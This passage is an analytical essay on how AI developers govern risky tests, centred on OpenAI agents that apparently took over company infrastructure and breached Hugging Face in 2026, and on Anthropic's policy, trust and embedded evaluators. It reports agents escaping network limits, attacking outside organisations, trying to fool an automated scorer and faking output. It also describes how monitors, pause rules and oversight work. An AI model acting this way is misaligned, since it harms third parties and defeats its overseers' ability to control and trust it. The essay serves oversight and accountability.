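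Stopping that run might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either. The attack came from runs that OpenAI launched from 7 July onward, after it had rebuilt the software service and closed the weakness it knew about. The decision to restart was therefore probably more important. Staff knew by then that agents had taken control of part of the company's infrastructure. They treated this as a security fault to repair, and the tests resumed two days after they found it. OpenAI's account does not mention anyone asking whether the test was still worth running.

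It is also unclear who could have stopped the test. The on-call staff only "advised", so the decision may have rested with the researchers who ran it or with security managers. The SAG could have recommended a halt and OpenAI's leadership could have ordered one, but the company did not report that either had heard of the problem before the attack. The answer would be clearer in an American animal laboratory, where the IACUC can halt an experiment itself.

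### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI accepted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Many of its changes concern methods (isolation and network access), but several affect who decides and what happens when nobody is sure.

The most important change is a rule for doubtful cases. Automated monitors now read the models' written reasoning and actions, and are meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of spotting trouble. The most serious alerts page safety, security and research staff at any hour. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), these staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, responders let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, similar doubts should stop a run.

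OpenAI calculated that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it was assessing its own system in hindsight. An earlier alert alone would not have been enough, because staff had an alert two weeks before the attack and let the run continue. Preventing a similar breach would therefore depend heavily on the rule on pausing. The weak point of that rule is the word "expected", because researchers who are close to finishing an expensive run have a reason to decide quickly that an alert is false.

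Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, about 20% of what the monitored models use, according to OpenAI. A company under commercial pressure could be tempted to cut monitoring later, particularly after a long period with no incidents.

OpenAI also plans to set the severity levels that trigger escalation, name the teams that must take part in a response, and decide who has the right to pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart. Presumably it had not assigned these rights before July. The company was also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered a page. In November 2026 it announced Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* news page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

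A further change covers part of the gap before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, requires a safety review before a model advances to each stage, from research to internal use to public release. A prototype like the one in the July attack would at least need a review before staff began using it more widely. The SAG's role is less definite, because OpenAI wrote only that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the group, under the SSC's oversight. If "may" means that managers choose which cases to refer, the group will see only those that somebody below it already thinks are difficult.

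### The review by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI asked for an outside review of the incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR carried it out with Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices. Their 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report.

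METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the review in unusual detail, so a reader can check which of the five kinds of independence it had.

| Question | Terms of the review |
|---|---|
| Who appointed the reviewers | OpenAI, which also set the dates that they could examine |
| Who paid them | OpenAI paid no fee, but gave them free use of its models worth about $400,000 |
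| Who reviewed alongside them | Only outsiders |
| What they could see | About 1,300 records of what agents did and thought, more than 70,000 messages and files, and nine researchers who answered questions |
| What they could stop | Nothing, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report |

The review's main limits were the period it covered and the questions its reviewers could consider. OpenAI set the period at 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records came from 7 July or later. This left out the sighting in May, the agents' earlier training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The alert of 27 June fell inside the period, but the reviewers had no mandate to assess whether staff had responded well.

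They had seven questions, six similar to ones METR had proposed and one added by OpenAI. The questions were which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed. None of the questions was about what OpenAI's employees had decided. The two sides also agreed to leave out the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to fix the problem.

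The reviewers got better evidence over time. They had planned to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits. At first they had about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted the limitations of this set in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 records chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The reviewers then took 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one, which satisfied them that they had most of the relevant activity.

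The reviewers could not run the prototype, which OpenAI had locked away even from its own researchers. They had no direct access to the company's infrastructure and had to ask for data. Because the records were so long, they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The reviewers warned that the agents were less reliable than human researchers and hard to check.

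OpenAI had considerable influence over the text. It could redact any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, although the reviewers' private report had contained more than 100. The reviewers also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places after OpenAI commented. They stated at the front that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

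A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, argued against calling such a review independent, because OpenAI could withhold access, free computing or an invitation to the next investigation if it disliked the result. The Gujarat auditors had the same problem, except that their reward was future fees instead of future access.

METR openly acknowledged that it knew a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this had affected some of its decisions while drafting. It stood by its conclusions and thought the arrangement set a good precedent. Still, readers cannot know how the report would have looked without that pressure.

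There is some evidence that the reviewers still reached their own conclusions. OpenAI said the agents were looking for the solutions to their tasks. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and had little need to steal the answers. The outside report also gave figures unflattering to OpenAI. About 1,200 agents had used the main message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. In about 7% of the records the reviewers checked, agents had faked some of the output, although only on a small scale.

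The two reports are hard to reconcile on that last point. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed to alter these records had affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The reviewers found faked output in the records OpenAI gave them, which they took to be the real ones. The reports may describe different logs. METR could not resolve this before publication because it did not see OpenAI's report in advance and was not responsible for checking it.

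The review was therefore a fairly independent study of how the agents behaved, but it barely examined how OpenAI approves and supervises its tests. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse the training data. The reviewers in the OpenAI case could not run the models or analyse the training data.

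### The pauses and the shelved release

After the attack, OpenAI repeatedly stopped work that it wanted to do.

| Decision in 2026 | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| July: stopped ExploitGym, and then the prototype | The attack on Hugging Face |
| August: paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and held back its largest planned training run | The attack, and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity |
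| September: paused training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools | An agent in a training run that reached an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India |
| September: shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |

*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) linked the September pause to an agent that had bypassed internet restrictions. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, 2026) linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. In both accounts, the pause followed an incident. OpenAI promised to resume training only once it was confident that it had extra safeguards.

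OpenAI wrote in August that its stricter security had been very expensive and had delayed its research, and many jobs involving Astra remained paused until staff could move them to safer systems. TNW had reported that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, a time when delays are especially unwelcome. A review process that approved whatever managers wanted would not have led to this expense and delay.

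Three of the four decisions nevertheless came after an agent had done something it should not have. Staff did not stop the agents' work after the warnings in May and June, and OpenAI shut down ExploitGym only after another company had suffered the damage. On this evidence, OpenAI is much better at refusing after an incident than before one.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that internal review can block a model before release. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) describes a model that failed its tests before the public could use it. OpenAI's November post on managing frontier risk also discussed holding the model back. The company found a problem itself and acted on it, as an approval process should.

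However, it came two months after the attack and involved a similar fault, since the July agents had also gone beyond the limits of their task. Staff may have tested for that fault, and taken it seriously, because of what had happened at Hugging Face. Learning from the accident would still be a good result. But the decision doesn't show whether the company would have refused without the accident, and no case from before July is available for comparison.

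Astra is a weaker case for refusal. OpenAI judged on 7 August that the model might be Critical, and immediately required monitoring whenever it used tools. The company confirmed the rating at the start of September in *Path to Astra* (2026), and AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that release to selected customers began two days later. The framework allows this because it requires safeguards for a Critical model, not a ban. OpenAI's highest risk rating therefore led to a short delay, more protection and a limited release. That may have been the right decision, but OpenAI again changed how it proceeded without questioning the model's purpose.

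Outsiders also cannot easily tell which reviewer, if any, was responsible for these decisions. OpenAI's August announcement mentions neither the SAG nor the SSC, and TNW pointed out that the company had not disclosed who decided to slow down. If managers imposed the pauses themselves, that shows managers can be careful, which is reassuring but depends on who the managers are. The pauses would be strong evidence of the SSC's power if it insisted on them against managers' wishes. To find out which happened, an outsider would need the committee's records, or at least a list of the cases it considered and the changes it required.

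The same records would show how many requests the reviewers turned down. Nobody can calculate an approval rate from a shelved release and three pauses without knowing how many runs, tests and releases went ahead in the same months. The animal committees' approval rate was known, but there was very little information on the quality of their refusals.

In September 2026 OpenAI also proposed using safety cases before training, instead of only before release. Like Stanford's review, this would come when stopping wastes the least work, and it would cover prototypes that never reach the public. Its effect would depend on who reviews the safety case. A developer that both writes and judges its own safety case is still reviewing itself, and even a good safety case does not show that anybody needs the model.

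## Anthropic: a company policy, a trust and evaluators placed inside

Two executives at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, approve the company's judgements about risk. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can elect most of the company's directors. Since October 2026, six outside evaluators have worked inside the company, with much the same access as its risk staff.

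### Who approves a risk assessment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the company's rules. It is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, first published in 2023, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. The policy's central document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Staff specialists assess how dangerous the models are and how well the safeguards work, then ask colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, to look for weaknesses. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development and release can go ahead.

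The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report after the two executives have approved it. Both bodies must also give their approval if a comparison with other companies' models plays a "major role" in Anthropic's case. Suppose Anthropic concluded that a new model could help somebody make a weapon, but that a rival's public model already gave the same help. Releasing Anthropic's model would add little risk even though the total risk was large, and the two executives could not approve a release on that argument without the board and the Trust. The policy does not specify who decides whether the comparison plays a major role.

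Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment in public. Anthropic eventually wants them to finish before the board looks at the report, but does not yet promise this. Anthropic must arrange a full outside review only if a model has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review.

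Employees are another check. At least 200 of them read the complete report, and any employee can report a breach of the policy anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. The board gets a quarterly summary of these reports. A channel like this might have got OpenAI's early warnings to the right people before the attack on Hugging Face. But employees gain if the company does well, so they are less likely to object to its plans than to a broken rule.

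### Weighing benefits

Anthropic must explain in each Risk Report whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. This is a form of harm-benefit analysis, and it makes purpose part of the approval.

The difficulty is what Anthropic counts as a benefit. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic of AI companies. Amodei wrote that Anthropic can push the whole industry towards safer practice, and can do so far more effectively if it is at the frontier. If he is right, building a more capable model is itself a benefit, because it keeps Anthropic in a position to influence other companies.

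That argument may be correct, but it would support nearly any new model. It also comes from the person who approves the report. An outside reviewer could dispute it, since Anthropic asks reviewers whether they disagree with any of the report's key claims. The other questions concern the information, the reasoning, the redactions and ways to reduce risk, so a reviewer could answer nearly all of them without considering whether anyone needs the model.

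### What the trust can do

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 with five trustees. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a forum post from the time, quotes the company's plan for the trust to elect a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who included the heads of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Evidence Action, a global health charity. Under the 2023 design, trustees elect their own successors, which Schuett and colleagues associate with greater independence.

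The details became clearer in October 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), which American companies must submit before selling shares to the public. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the trust holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove most of the directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly and would have to appoint directors willing to do so.

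The seven founders hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and the employees together could overrule the trust. If so, the trust has the least power when trustees want to stop a model and the founders do not, which is the dispute that matters most here. Amodei, who approves the Risk Reports, is a founder, as is his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president and board chair.

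Mowshowitz also thought the trust looked better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The board's safety and risk committee consisted of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, whereas a professor of machine learning chairs OpenAI's equivalent. People from outside the field may be more willing to ask whether a model is worth building, but experience on the Swedish animal committees suggests they often defer to the specialists.

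### The end of the pledge to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a dangerous level and the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. By version 2.2, from May 2025, the pledge was less rigid, and the company could respond to missing safeguards by quickly reducing the risk to an acceptable level until the safeguards were ready.

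Version 3, released in February 2026, removed the general pledge. Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it promises to delay its own work only in particular circumstances.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
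| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if it stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. The company added in April that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances.

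Critics mainly object that a promise that depends on competitors is weakest when competition is fierce. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Calvin listed the change among his reasons for doubting the company. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

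A company that stops alone may achieve little, but if every developer reasons this way, none of them will stop. The conditions for delay are also narrow, because several companies release leading models within weeks of one another and Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that nobody is close behind.

Amodei's best counterexample is the Mythos models. He wrote that Anthropic had them in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use for hacking. Until then it offered them only to selected partners for defensive work, and he thinks the company lost much of a lead of several months as a result. This is his own account, but the delay set the company back, and no version of its policy in force at the time clearly required it. Like OpenAI's limited release of Astra, the delay affected how and when the public got the models,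 but not the decision to build them.

### How close is Claude to doing the research?

The automated research threshold determines when outside review becomes compulsory and when most of the promises to delay apply. Anthropic wrote the threshold, revises it and judges whether its own models have crossed it.

A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress runs at double both the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace from before AI systems contributed much, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

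Suppose the fastest earlier pace was 10 units a year. A shortage of chips would now cut it to 4, but Claude's help raises it to 12. Claude has tripled the pace of research, but 12 is only a fifth above the old record, so the threshold is not crossed. Anthropic confirmed this reading in July 2026, arguing that if other factors keep cancelling out the help from AI, progress may continue steadily rather than run away. That is reasonable if the aim is to detect runaway progress. But a model that triples the pace of research is doing a great deal of work that people must check, and Anthropic has to cover the danger this creates under a separate threshold for misaligned systems.

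The 2025 policy also had a lower threshold, for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Version 3 appeared two weeks later, and the current policy has no entry-level threshold, although Anthropic wrote that it might add earlier thresholds. An outsider cannot tell whether the company dropped the threshold because it was a poor measure or because a model was about to cross it. Version 3 also introduced more frequent reports, which partly make up for the loss.

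In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment to be low and found no sustained doubling of the pace of AI research. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it published the card about three weeks before announcing that outsiders had employee-like access.

The same month, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. It acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings. A model might overrate or underrate its own contributions or those of a sister model, and the company's staff would have trouble noticing either error. Anthropic warns about this problem in its policy, which advises that once AI systems do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, the people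 relying on it should consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence.

A remedy used in Gujarat would fit here. Outside researchers could rate a random fifth of the same tasks without seeing the model's ratings, and Anthropic could publish how much the two sets of ratings differed. People can check, at least roughly, who did most of the work on a task.

### Security tests that reached real organisations

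On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them internal, had broken into three real organisations during security tests. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April, about three months before the disclosure. The announcement came ten days after OpenAI had linked its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face, which may have prompted Anthropic to look.

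Anthropic then stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September it disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Either the earlier search had missed it or the first changes had not prevented it.

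The policy has no step for approving individual security tests. The executives approve reports on models every few months, but a misconfigured test can go wrong in an afternoon. A reviewer who read the plan for each test could still have missed the fault if the plan described a sealed network and the staff then built an open one, so somebody has to examine the test as built. A second team could check before every run whether the test machines can reach the outside world.

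Anthropic also judged the cause of the breaches itself. It wrote to Congress that they were best understood as the result of misconfiguration and not as evidence of "misaligned goals", but later withdrew that description. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Misconfiguration explains how a model could reach a real organisation, but it explains the attack as well only if the model believed that its target was part of the test. Anthropic trained the model, so it has an obvious interest in concluding that the model believed this. An investigator with no such interest would be better placed to determine whether it did.

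### Evaluators inside the company

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei asked every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would match it.

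The case for embedding evaluators is that testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do harm inside the company long before release, and that much depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings. A test of the finished model could not have caught the fault behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests AI models and has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if the idea spread, but the events at OpenAI support its argument.

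On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, the six evaluators have company laptops, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the design because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic said it would generally try to share such details where a risk assessment really needed them.

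METR will publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them but can remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. If METR thinks a removal is excessive, it can object publicly without revealing the removed content. These terms are better than those METR had at OpenAI in August, when the company could redact any non-public information. They were also hard to get, with Reuters reporting earlier that week that both companies wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish.

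Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has also arranged work with Faculty, which is Accenture's AI business, and has begun talks with Hugging Face.

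The five kinds of independence vary a good deal between the bodies that check Anthropic.

| | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Reviewers of Risk Reports | METR's embedded team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | Anthropic's board at first, then the trustees | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | Anthropic |
| Who pays them | Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic | Reviewers may have no financial stake in Anthropic | Anthropic provides offices and equipment, and wants evaluators who do not depend on it financially |
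| Who sits with them | Other trustees | Other outsiders | Other outsiders, in Anthropic's offices |
| What they may see | Risk Reports, internal comments and regular briefings | Risk Reports with few redactions | Most of what Anthropic's risk staff see |
| What they can stop | Releases that Anthropic justifies mainly by comparison with rivals | Nothing | Nothing |

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the newsletter writer SE Gyges argued that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compared this with auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the client would have to withdraw.

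Anthropic's policy has a similar rule for people who review its Risk Reports. Neither they nor their managers may have a family tie, a romantic relationship or a shared home with anyone at the company. The rule does not cover friendship, which is probably the more common problem in a small field. It also does not remove the commercial problem found in the Gujarat experiment, because Anthropic still chooses its own evaluators.

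The team's size is a more immediate limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the arrangement but thought six people could not audit a frontier AI company. Anthropic had compared the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow methods developed over decades. He said six people reading everything a risk team produces would have little time left for their own tests. He suggested watching whether the number of evaluators grows as the models become more capable.

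By late October METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Mowshowitz reported that METR had questioned the company's methods in one of them but agreed that the risk was low. If the embedded team concludes that a risk is high, it can publish that finding, but only the executives, the board or the trust can act on it.

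## Internal audit and outside auditors for AI companies: proposals and laws

METR's evaluators work inside Anthropic because the company invited them. Most other AI companies have promised less outside scrutiny, and few have promised an independent internal unit to check how they manage risk. Researchers have proposed internal audit units, ethics boards and regular outside audits as remedies. Governments and companies have begun to adopt parts of these proposals.

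### What twelve companies have promised

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published frameworks describing how they would manage catastrophic risks. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored all twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

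The researchers drew up 65 criteria by adapting risk management practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%. A company that promised to do something scored higher than one that said it "may consider" doing it. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all the scores.

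Anthropic came first with 34% overall, OpenAI got 33%, and the median was 18%. The next table shows how five of the companies scored on independent checks.

| | Internal audit | Outside audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% | 10% or less |
| G42 | 25% | 90% | 10% or less |

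Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, for writing that its framework was subject to independent internal audit. It did not score higher because the auditors might check only whether staff had followed procedure. Only OpenAI and Naver scored above 25% on having a board risk committee.

Companies were more willing to promise outside audits, but the promises were often narrow. Anthropic's policy at the time called for an outside review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could check whether staff had written a report on a model's dangerous abilities and sent it to the right people, but not whether the report's conclusion was right. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without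 interference.

Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. It would get 54% overall and 75% on governance, where the median was 20%. They suggest that governance has the widest gap because the tools already exist in banking and aviation but AI companies have not adopted them. By contrast, measuring the risk of a new model may need methods that nobody has invented yet.

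The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. For example, xAI promised to publish evaluation results and then released its model Grok 4 without the usual report. The scores can also understate what companies do. Large listed companies commonly have internal auditors, so Amazon's zero probably means only that its AI framework gives them no role. A company also gets credit for promising an audit even if it would choose an incompetent auditor.

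SaferAI had its own conflict of interest because it helped write G42's framework, which ranked third. The researchers disclosed this and published the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether they scored G42 too generously.

Some of the scores are already out of date. The study assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. Two other companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both frameworks became vaguer. xAI had committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but now wrote only that it "may" give them unredacted documents. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that oversaw its framework, but now referred to an "appropriate governance function", so an outsider could no longer tell who was responsible.

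### An internal audit unit that reports to the board

Jonas Schuett, who led the study of ethics boards, also argued for internal audit in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). He notes that company directors are legally responsible for overseeing risk, but most work part-time and learn about the company from the executives they are meant to oversee, who may tell them only what the directors want to hear.

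Many large companies, especially banks, divide responsibility for managing risk into three "lines". The first line is the people who make the product and manage its risks day to day. The second is a group of specialists who support and challenge them. The third is internal audit, which reports to the board instead of to the managers.

Suppose an AI company trains a new model, and its safety team tests the model and rates the risk as low. The chief risk officer gives the board that rating, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust it. For example, the tests may have covered only English, or the people who ran them may have stood to earn a bonus for an early release. Internal audit gives the board a source of information that the executives don't control.

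Schuett describes several tasks for an internal audit unit in an AI company. It could ask how staff choose which dangerous abilities to test for, and compare their choices with other developers' tests. It could attend the meetings where staff interpret the results and challenge conclusions that favor releasing on schedule. It could hire outside hackers to probe the company's security. It could interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company follows its safety framework in practice or only as a formality. Employees who feared retaliation could bring their concerns to the unit, which would pass them to the board.

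Some of these tasks are relevant to what went wrong at OpenAI in 2026. One team saw agents reaching the internet in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incidents still did not know what was happening. An auditor who had asked earlier who must be told about such a sighting, and who may stop a test, might have found that the company had no clear answer. But auditors usually examine a process at intervals, so they probably would not have noticed the agents' activity.

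One limitation Schuett discusses is that senior managers can capture the internal audit unit. Even if the unit formally reports to the board, managers may influence it through friendships or the prospect of promotion, for instance. Research on other industries describes this as a constant struggle for internal auditors. Schuett proposes adding outside auditors, whose careers do not depend on the company. This helps only if the outside auditors are also hard to influence, and the Gujarat experiment showed that they can be lenient when the client chooses and pays them.

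Internal audit also depends on a few capable people, and hardly anyone is trained in both auditing and AI. Schuett suggests that companies hire auditors and teach them about AI, and train AI specialists as auditors. He adds that there is no established method for auditing AI developers and that any method would soon go out of date.

The evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that associate it with better financial results, stronger controls and less fraud. These are mostly correlations, and well-run companies may simply be more likely to have good internal auditors. In 2023 he found no sign that any leading AI developer had an internal audit unit, so nobody could study its effects at the companies he wants to adopt it.

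Internal auditors would be company employees with access to nearly everything, but they could not stop a project without the board. They would also have little reason to ask whether a model is worth building, since their task is to judge how well the company manages its risks. But if the company had promised to weigh benefits against risks, as Anthropic has, the auditors could check whether anyone had done so and had looked for evidence against the project.

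### An ethics board with a wider remit

An ethics board could discuss purpose more directly. Schuett and colleagues list six possible roles for one, the first of which is to advise the company's directors on strategy. The board could argue that the company should spend more on safety research, or that it should not increase its models' abilities faster than it can make them safe. It could object to a partnership with the military, or to new investors who care mainly about profit. Neither internal nor outside auditors would normally raise these questions about what the company should do at all.

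The other five roles are overseeing the release of models and research, helping to assess risks, reviewing how the company manages them, interpreting its ethical principles, and protecting whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues warn that if the board helps assess risks, other teams could rely on it and become less careful.

How much such a board could achieve depends partly on whether it is inside or outside the company. An internal board is part of the company, so its decisions can hardly be legally binding. An outside board can sign a contract that requires the company to follow its decisions, but it still could not force the company to obey. If the company went ahead with a release that the board had refused, the worst legal consequence would be paying damages for breach of contract, which a rich company might consider a reasonable price. An outside board might hurt the company more by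 publishing its objection or resigning.

A board set up as a separate legal body could also serve several AI companies. Schuett and colleagues think this would let it build expertise and spread its costs across them. The board might also depend less on any one company, provided that no single client paid most of its budget.

Disputes over appointments can end a board before it starts work. Google announced an eight-member outside council on AI and closed it a week later, after employees petitioned against two of the members. Schuett and colleagues recommend that a committee with time to vet candidates make the first appointments. They would let members be removed only for a serious reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and never for an unwelcome decision. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms, which can be renewed twice.

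Limited pay and time restrict what board members can find out. Axon's board had two official meetings a year, which is too few for anyone to check a complicated risk assessment. Meta's board has part-time members and a budget of $20 million a year. Full-time members would understand the company better, but most qualified people already have jobs.

An outside board also has to decide which information to believe. Schuett and colleagues point out that managers' reports may be too favourable and whistleblowers' reports too harsh, and they expect internal audit and outside auditors to give the most objective account. The ethics board could therefore rely on auditors to find out what the company is doing, then judge whether it should be doing it.

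The board's voting and meeting rules also affect whether it can act. If a decision needs a very large majority, the board will tend to do nothing. If only the company can call a special meeting, the board can't respond to an emergency that the company doesn't want to discuss.

A board with a wide remit and binding power would come closest to deciding whether a project should go ahead. Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to oppose such a board because it would take power away from them. A company can more easily accept a board that has only one of these features. Meta's board has binding power only over posts, while Axon's could discuss any plan but had no power to stop one.

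### Outside audits on the model of accounting

Company accounts face much more outside scrutiny than AI systems do. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a profession of AI auditors with access to confidential information. The auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Some of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that might do the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. They know the work well, but their employers would gain from a rule that made audits compulsory.

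An audit would cover the whole company. Brundage and colleagues argue that an outsider who tests a finished model learns little about models that only employees use, who can steal the software, or how managers decide that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI's prototype, which caused most of the damage at Hugging Face, was never meant for the public, so an audit of released products would have missed it.

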